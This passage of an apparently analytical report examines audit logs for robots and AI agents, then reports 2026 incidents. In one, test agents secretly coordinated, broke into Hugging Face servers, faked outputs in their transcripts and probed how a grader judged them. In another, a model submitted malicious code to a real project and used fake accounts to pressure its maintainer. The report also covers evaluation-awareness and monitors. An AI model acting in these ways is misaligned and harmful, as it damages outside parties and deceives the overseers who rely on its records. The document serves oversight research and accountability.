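Unlike the separate checksums in the 2022 draft standard for robot recorders, the chain can reveal a missing entry. But Chepuri and Srivastava note that an intruder could delete the whole log or replace the chain with an equally consistent new one. The checkpoint therefore periodically anchors the log by signing the latest hash or sending it to a separate trusted service. An investigator can then compare the log with a hash that the intruder could not reach.

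The interval between anchors determines how much recent history an intruder could rewrite unnoticed. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest anchoring after every privileged action where the risk is high, and once per mission in a low-risk simulator. Signatures also give no protection if the intruder has the signing key. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) propose that an independent service hold the key used to sign records of experiments, since an author who held it could sign anything.

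An operator can anchor a log without publishing it, because a hash reveals almost nothing about the entries behind it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for software agents that encrypts each entry, groups the entries into Merkle trees and publishes one 32-byte hash for each group on a public blockchain. If an investigator needs three entries out of a thousand, the operator can hand over the keys to those three alone. In tests on artificial workloads, the recorder detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history. Anchoring 100,000 entries in groups of 100 cost $2.30.

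A company that sells home robots could use such a scheme to commit publicly to a record without publishing anyone's floor plan. But if it refused to hand over the entries, the hash would show only that it had recorded something.

These recorders protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the recorded entries, but they do not establish that the log contains everything it should. Bindschaedler and colleagues call such completeness an "explicit non-goal" and warn that the recorder cannot guarantee the truth of anything written after an intruder has taken over the machine. Chepuri and Srivastava assume that the checkpoint records events correctly.

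### Why a signed log cannot rule out omissions

Zhao (2026) and co-authors examine this gap in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. They argue that an auditor has to settle four things before looking at any evidence about an agent: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts on a claim that an agent always follows a policy:

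- **Contradicted:** the records establish at least one violation.
- **Supported:** the records capture every relevant action, and every action complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names what is missing.

Zhao and co-authors illustrate the verdicts with an invented firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". They narrow this to a claim that an auditor can check: for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, a person had first approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server records the permissions, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm.

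| What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
| An email on which all three records agree, with approval four seconds before delivery | This email complied, but the claim needs the same check for all the others |
| An email to a press address, with a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no permission in the server's complete log | The claim is contradicted |
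| An email with no permission in the agent's log, from an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| A signed, hash-chained agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth, because someone else may have used the agent's account |

In the last case, the agent's log passes every cryptographic check, but an email may still be missing from it. Zhao and co-authors prove that no such check can rule out an omission when the audited party alone writes the log. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with permission, and logs them. In the other, it also sends *c* without permission but logs only *a* and *b*.

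The auditor receives the same log, with the same signatures and hashes, in both histories. Since the claim is true in one history and false in the other, the auditor cannot soundly answer "supported" or "contradicted", only "undecidable". Anchoring does not help, because the outside service received the hash of a log that never contained *c*.

A mail gateway that records *c* distinguishes the two histories. Even so, the claim that every email was approved is easier to contradict than to support. One unapproved email contradicts it if the record of permissions is complete, but supporting it requires a record that would have captured every email the agent sent.

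The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate and outside the audited party's control. In the example, however, the firm that owns the agent also owns the gateway and the server, although other departments run them. That separation may be enough for a manager checking on a software team, but it should not be enough for a regulator checking on the firm. The EU's logging duties don't require more separation, since Article 12 requires records but doesn't specify who should write them.

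Browsers deal with omissions in certificate logs by rejecting certificates that lack proof of logging. Similarly, Zhao and co-authors suggest that a firm's email gateway check for a permission before it delivers each email from the firm's AI agent, so that an agent that bypassed the approval system could not send any.

### An experiment with 28 false records

Zhao and co-authors cite *Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), as evidence that integrity and completeness differ in practice. Dai, Yang and colleagues studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between an AI model and its tools, and found that a hash chain flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications. The harness usually also writes the record of what the agent did.

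Researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming harness, and made aider write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified every time, which was almost inevitable because the harness computed the hashes over entries that were already false. A second log, which a separate program kept of the traffic between the harness and the model, exposed the false entries in all 28 runs.

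The researchers knew what was false in those records, which made the comparison easy. They made a later test harder by fixing the rules for comparing the two logs before collecting data. On 84 runs with another company's model, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on the unaltered records, but it found genuine gaps in 15 of them. When the model requested several actions at once, the SWE-agent harness rejected the request and recorded neither the request nor the rejection.

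Reading records carefully was a poor substitute for having a second log. The AI examiner that best distinguished altered records from clean ones detected 49% of the altered ones, and a panel of human readers detected 37%. Yet none of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

They also tested a harness that changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model, so the agent's record and the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The second log exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test failed, because it also recorded directly whether the test program had succeeded. A robot with spoofed sensors poses much the same problem, and an investigator would need a measurement that did not come through those sensors.

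### Witnesses to what a robot does

One premise of the argument from embodied AI is that a robot's acts leave witnesses whom its maker does not control. This outside evidence can help show whether a log is complete. A robot that hits a shelf leaves a dent whether or not it logs the collision, and an injured worker may report an accident that the log omits. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) bases its test cases on 42 robot accidents in public US workplace safety records. Cruise's engineer expected a bystander's video to reveal that the robotaxi had moved again, which no signature on Cruise's own data could have revealed.

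Such witnesses can usually contradict a claim but not support it. Suppose the maker of a care robot says that it never enters the bathroom. A photograph of the robot beside the bath would contradict this, but no number of photographs taken in the kitchen would establish it, because nobody watches the robot all the time. Supporting the claim would require something like a sensor on the bathroom door that detects every entry and is controlled by someone other than the maker.

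Many harmful acts, such as spying through a robot vacuum, also leave no physical trace. In a warehouse, the cameras may belong to the company that runs the robots, and in a private home, the only witness may be the person the robot injured.

Software agents leave records with other people too. An agent's email passes through the recipient's mail server, and an agent that attacks another company's computers, as some did in 2026, may leave entries in that company's logs. The company that supplies an agent's model may also store the agent's calls to it. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their second log byte for byte. Nobody can compare a video of a robot with its log of joint angles that exactly, so a person has to judge whether they show the same movement. A robot on a busy street has more outside witnesses than an agent that only edits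 files on its operator's computer, but possibly fewer than an agent that sends emails and makes payments.

A robot body also adds a new way for a faithfully kept log to be wrong, because the robot depends on its sensors for information about its surroundings. Chepuri and Srivastava consider a robot whose positioning system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103. Their checkpoint could approve an action in the wrong room, and the hash chain would preserve the mistaken location. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, found that even authenticated robot data need not match what the robot physically did if the person checking has no independent sensor.

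More detail would not solve this, because TRACE's chain from laser scan to action would start from the false reading. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) concludes from tests on records of organisations' decisions that a false record can pass every mechanical check, and that establishing whether a record is true takes something outside the record. Audita has the robots in a fleet sign every command they send one another, but Du and Chen acknowledge that it cannot detect influence that bypasses those messages, for example through the robots' shared surroundings.

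In the hospital, a sensor on the door of Room 103 could supply the missing evidence. It would have to run on a separate system, since an intruder who controlled both the sensor and the robot could make their records agree. It would expose patients much less than a camera would, because it needs to record only that something passed through the door and when.

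## Software agents that attacked outside systems in 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 can be used to test whether the argument from embodied AI also holds for AI without a body. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. OpenAI and AISI both had transcripts of what their agents had done.

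### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks and measures how well AI can attack software. Each task identifies a flaw in a program, and the agent must use it to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Some of these may be impossible.

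On 8 July, agents that were stuck began leaving each other messages on an internal service they shared. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale. Between 11 and 13 July, the attackers ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

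Hugging Face noticed the agents before OpenAI did and cut them off on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

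OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an internal service to exchange messages during an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI's rebuild erased the messages. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. As with Cloudflare's unread certificate alerts, the warnings came before the damage but did not reach anyone who would act on them.

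### What the investigators received

OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyse the data.

The investigators received transcripts of each agent's actions and its raw reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers partly for commercial reasons. They kept asking for more data, and their findings changed as they got it.

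| Visit | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and the full message board late on the last day | Too much uncertainty for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time and more answers from staff | The transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board | Coverage of over 90%, and the discovery that agents had faked parts of their records |

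To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched for the agent that wrote each one. In the final set of transcripts, they found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and the agent that probably wrote each of six more. In the earlier set, they could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack. The check worked because the board and the transcripts covered the same events, although OpenAI held both records.

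### What the transcripts established

The transcripts suggest that many of the agents joined the attack mainly to find out how they would be graded. OpenAI (2026) had at first explained it differently, saying that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and their reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. About 60 gave finding out how the grader worked as their main reason, and about 30 gave finding solutions or other agents' transcripts.

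OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and passed. A company that thought the agents were only looking for answers might have just hidden the answers better. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary cause, but it now also rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

The reasoning also helped to distinguish a malfunction from an attack that someone had ordered. Hugging Face could establish from its own logs what the agents had done, but probably not whether a person had told them to. With these software agents, the difficulty was much the same as telling a hijacked robot from a faulty one.

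The agents tampered with evidence because they expected a grader. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain command outputs that an agent had faked. One transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" as the output of a command that should have printed "REAL". Every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious test like this one, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their written reasoning, and in the examples that Wijk and colleagues quote, they openly discuss the fakes there. An investigator who received only the list of actions would have found the fakes harder to spot.

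Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, responds to the incident by proposing a record outside the agents' reach, with hashes of important events anchored on a blockchain. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the computers it ran on and might have edited it. Anchored hashes would have revealed any later change to a message, but not the faked outputs, which were already false when the system recorded them.

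### What the investigators could not see or publish

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour during a fixed period ending on 13 July. The investigation therefore did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research network, which lasted until 19 July. It also did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how extensive the damage was, or how training had produced the behaviour.

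The investigators also could not question or rerun the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution against another break-in, but it prevented the most direct test of what had caused this one.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave harmful code an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

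OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the investigators' private report to the company. It also withheld figures such as how much computing each agent could use. The investigators marked these gaps and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators on that, but this is better than having to rely only on the company under investigation.

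### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI had programs that read its models' reasoning and raised alerts, but it had not run them on these tests. It later ran its current monitoring system on the records of the incident, and says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is some of the most direct evidence in these cases that records can help stop an attack, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. The company also says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors, so they may do less well on incidents unlike this one.

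OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule addresses the failure in June, when staff investigated an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI also paused some training and reported the flaws in the internal service to the company that makes it. A repair could also benefit that company's other customers.

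Most of this security gain came from OpenAI reading its own records, which does not require disclosure. The outsiders' contribution is harder to measure, but their requests led OpenAI to assemble a much fuller set of transcripts, and their findings informed OpenAI's report. Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July probably also helped OpenAI connect the activity on its network with the break-in.

### The UK test and its replay

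AISI's incident took place from 25 to 28 July. Its technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the most serious known case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

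AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In August the institute listed five factors that might have contributed to the incident. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, they included these conditions and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online. The factors were plausible, but the list could not show which of them mattered.

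For its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI replayed the scenario with changes. To test whether the model had mistaken the developer for part of the exercise, the institute told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Ignorance therefore seems a poor explanation, unless the model did not believe what it was told.

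Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models detecting the test, and that part might not carry over to real work.

Stored transcripts also let organisations look for incidents they had missed. AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. In all four, a test meant to be a closed simulation was connected to the internet by mistake.

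### Evaluators inside the companies

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident arrived more than a week after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack, and they had to negotiate for data. By November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced longer-term arrangements.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
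| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto their reports | They publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI set out its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

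An evaluator already on site might see a warning like OpenAI's in May early enough to act on it, if the agreed scope covers it. These arrangements are too new for anyone to know whether that happens.

### Why a few readers may be enough

The raw transcripts of the Hugging Face attack contain working attack methods, stolen credentials and some of Hugging Face's private data. Publishing them would have helped attackers, and few defenders have the time or computing power to read them. Three investigators with the full transcripts were enough to revise the explanation of the attack and discover the faked outputs. Other AI companies can act on those findings without the transcripts, for example by checking whether their own agents exchange messages or alter their logs. An attacker would learn much less from the findings than from the transcripts.

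Keeping the transcripts on OpenAI's premises reduced the risk of a leak but made errors harder to correct. The investigators could not recheck some details after they left, and they admit losing track of which agent wrote one passage they quote. Evaluators who take data off a company's premises become targets for attack. METR (2026) sorts company data into four levels of sensitivity, with hidden reasoning in the second-highest. It gives staff only the permissions they need and monitors its systems for signs of attack.

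Evaluators with limited access still depend on the company. OpenAI chose the period, had to agree to the questions and supplied the data. Its first selection left out about 70% of the relevant activity, which the investigators discovered by comparing it with the message board. Wijk and colleagues also say that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An air accident agency does not have this concern, because it doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate.

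### How these agents compare with robots

Hugging Face could describe the attack in more detail than most bystanders could describe a robot accident. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which it recovered from logs the agents had left on another company's computer and matched with its own logs. Identifying the attacker was harder. A robot that has injured someone is usually still at the scene and marked with its maker's name, but these agents had reached Hugging Face through other parties' systems, and OpenAI did not announce that they were its own until eight days after Hugging Face had cut them off. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have witnessed the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own network.

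Replaying a decision is easier with software agents than with robots. AISI's model faced a situation made up largely of text, so the institute could change one sentence, run the model again and compare how often it attacked. An engineer can also feed a robot's recorded sensor data back into its software to see whether it makes the same decision. But if the robot turns left instead of right, the recording no longer shows what its camera would have seen, and the engineer needs a simulator to work out how everyone nearby would have moved. Software agents have a milder version of this problem when they deal with people, since nobody knows how the developer in the UK case would have answered a different message. Replaying the whole Hugging Face attack would be much harder than replaying one agent's choice, because it involved hundreds of agents that influenced one another and servers that have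 since changed. Still, investigators can probably learn more about causes from a software agent's record than from an equally detailed record of a robot, which counts against the idea that a body makes records more useful.

The severity of harm supports the embodied argument. Hugging Face could revoke the stolen credentials, and when it disclosed the attack it had found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. It could not take back the private data they had copied, but nobody was hurt. Nobody could undo the injuries of the woman whom Cruise's robotaxi dragged. A record that prevents a second accident is therefore usually worth more when the system is a robot, although an agent that broke into a hospital's computers could also injure people. Software attacks can grow faster, however. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours of one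 agent finding a way in, and a company with only a few hundred robots could not send them all to one place that quickly.
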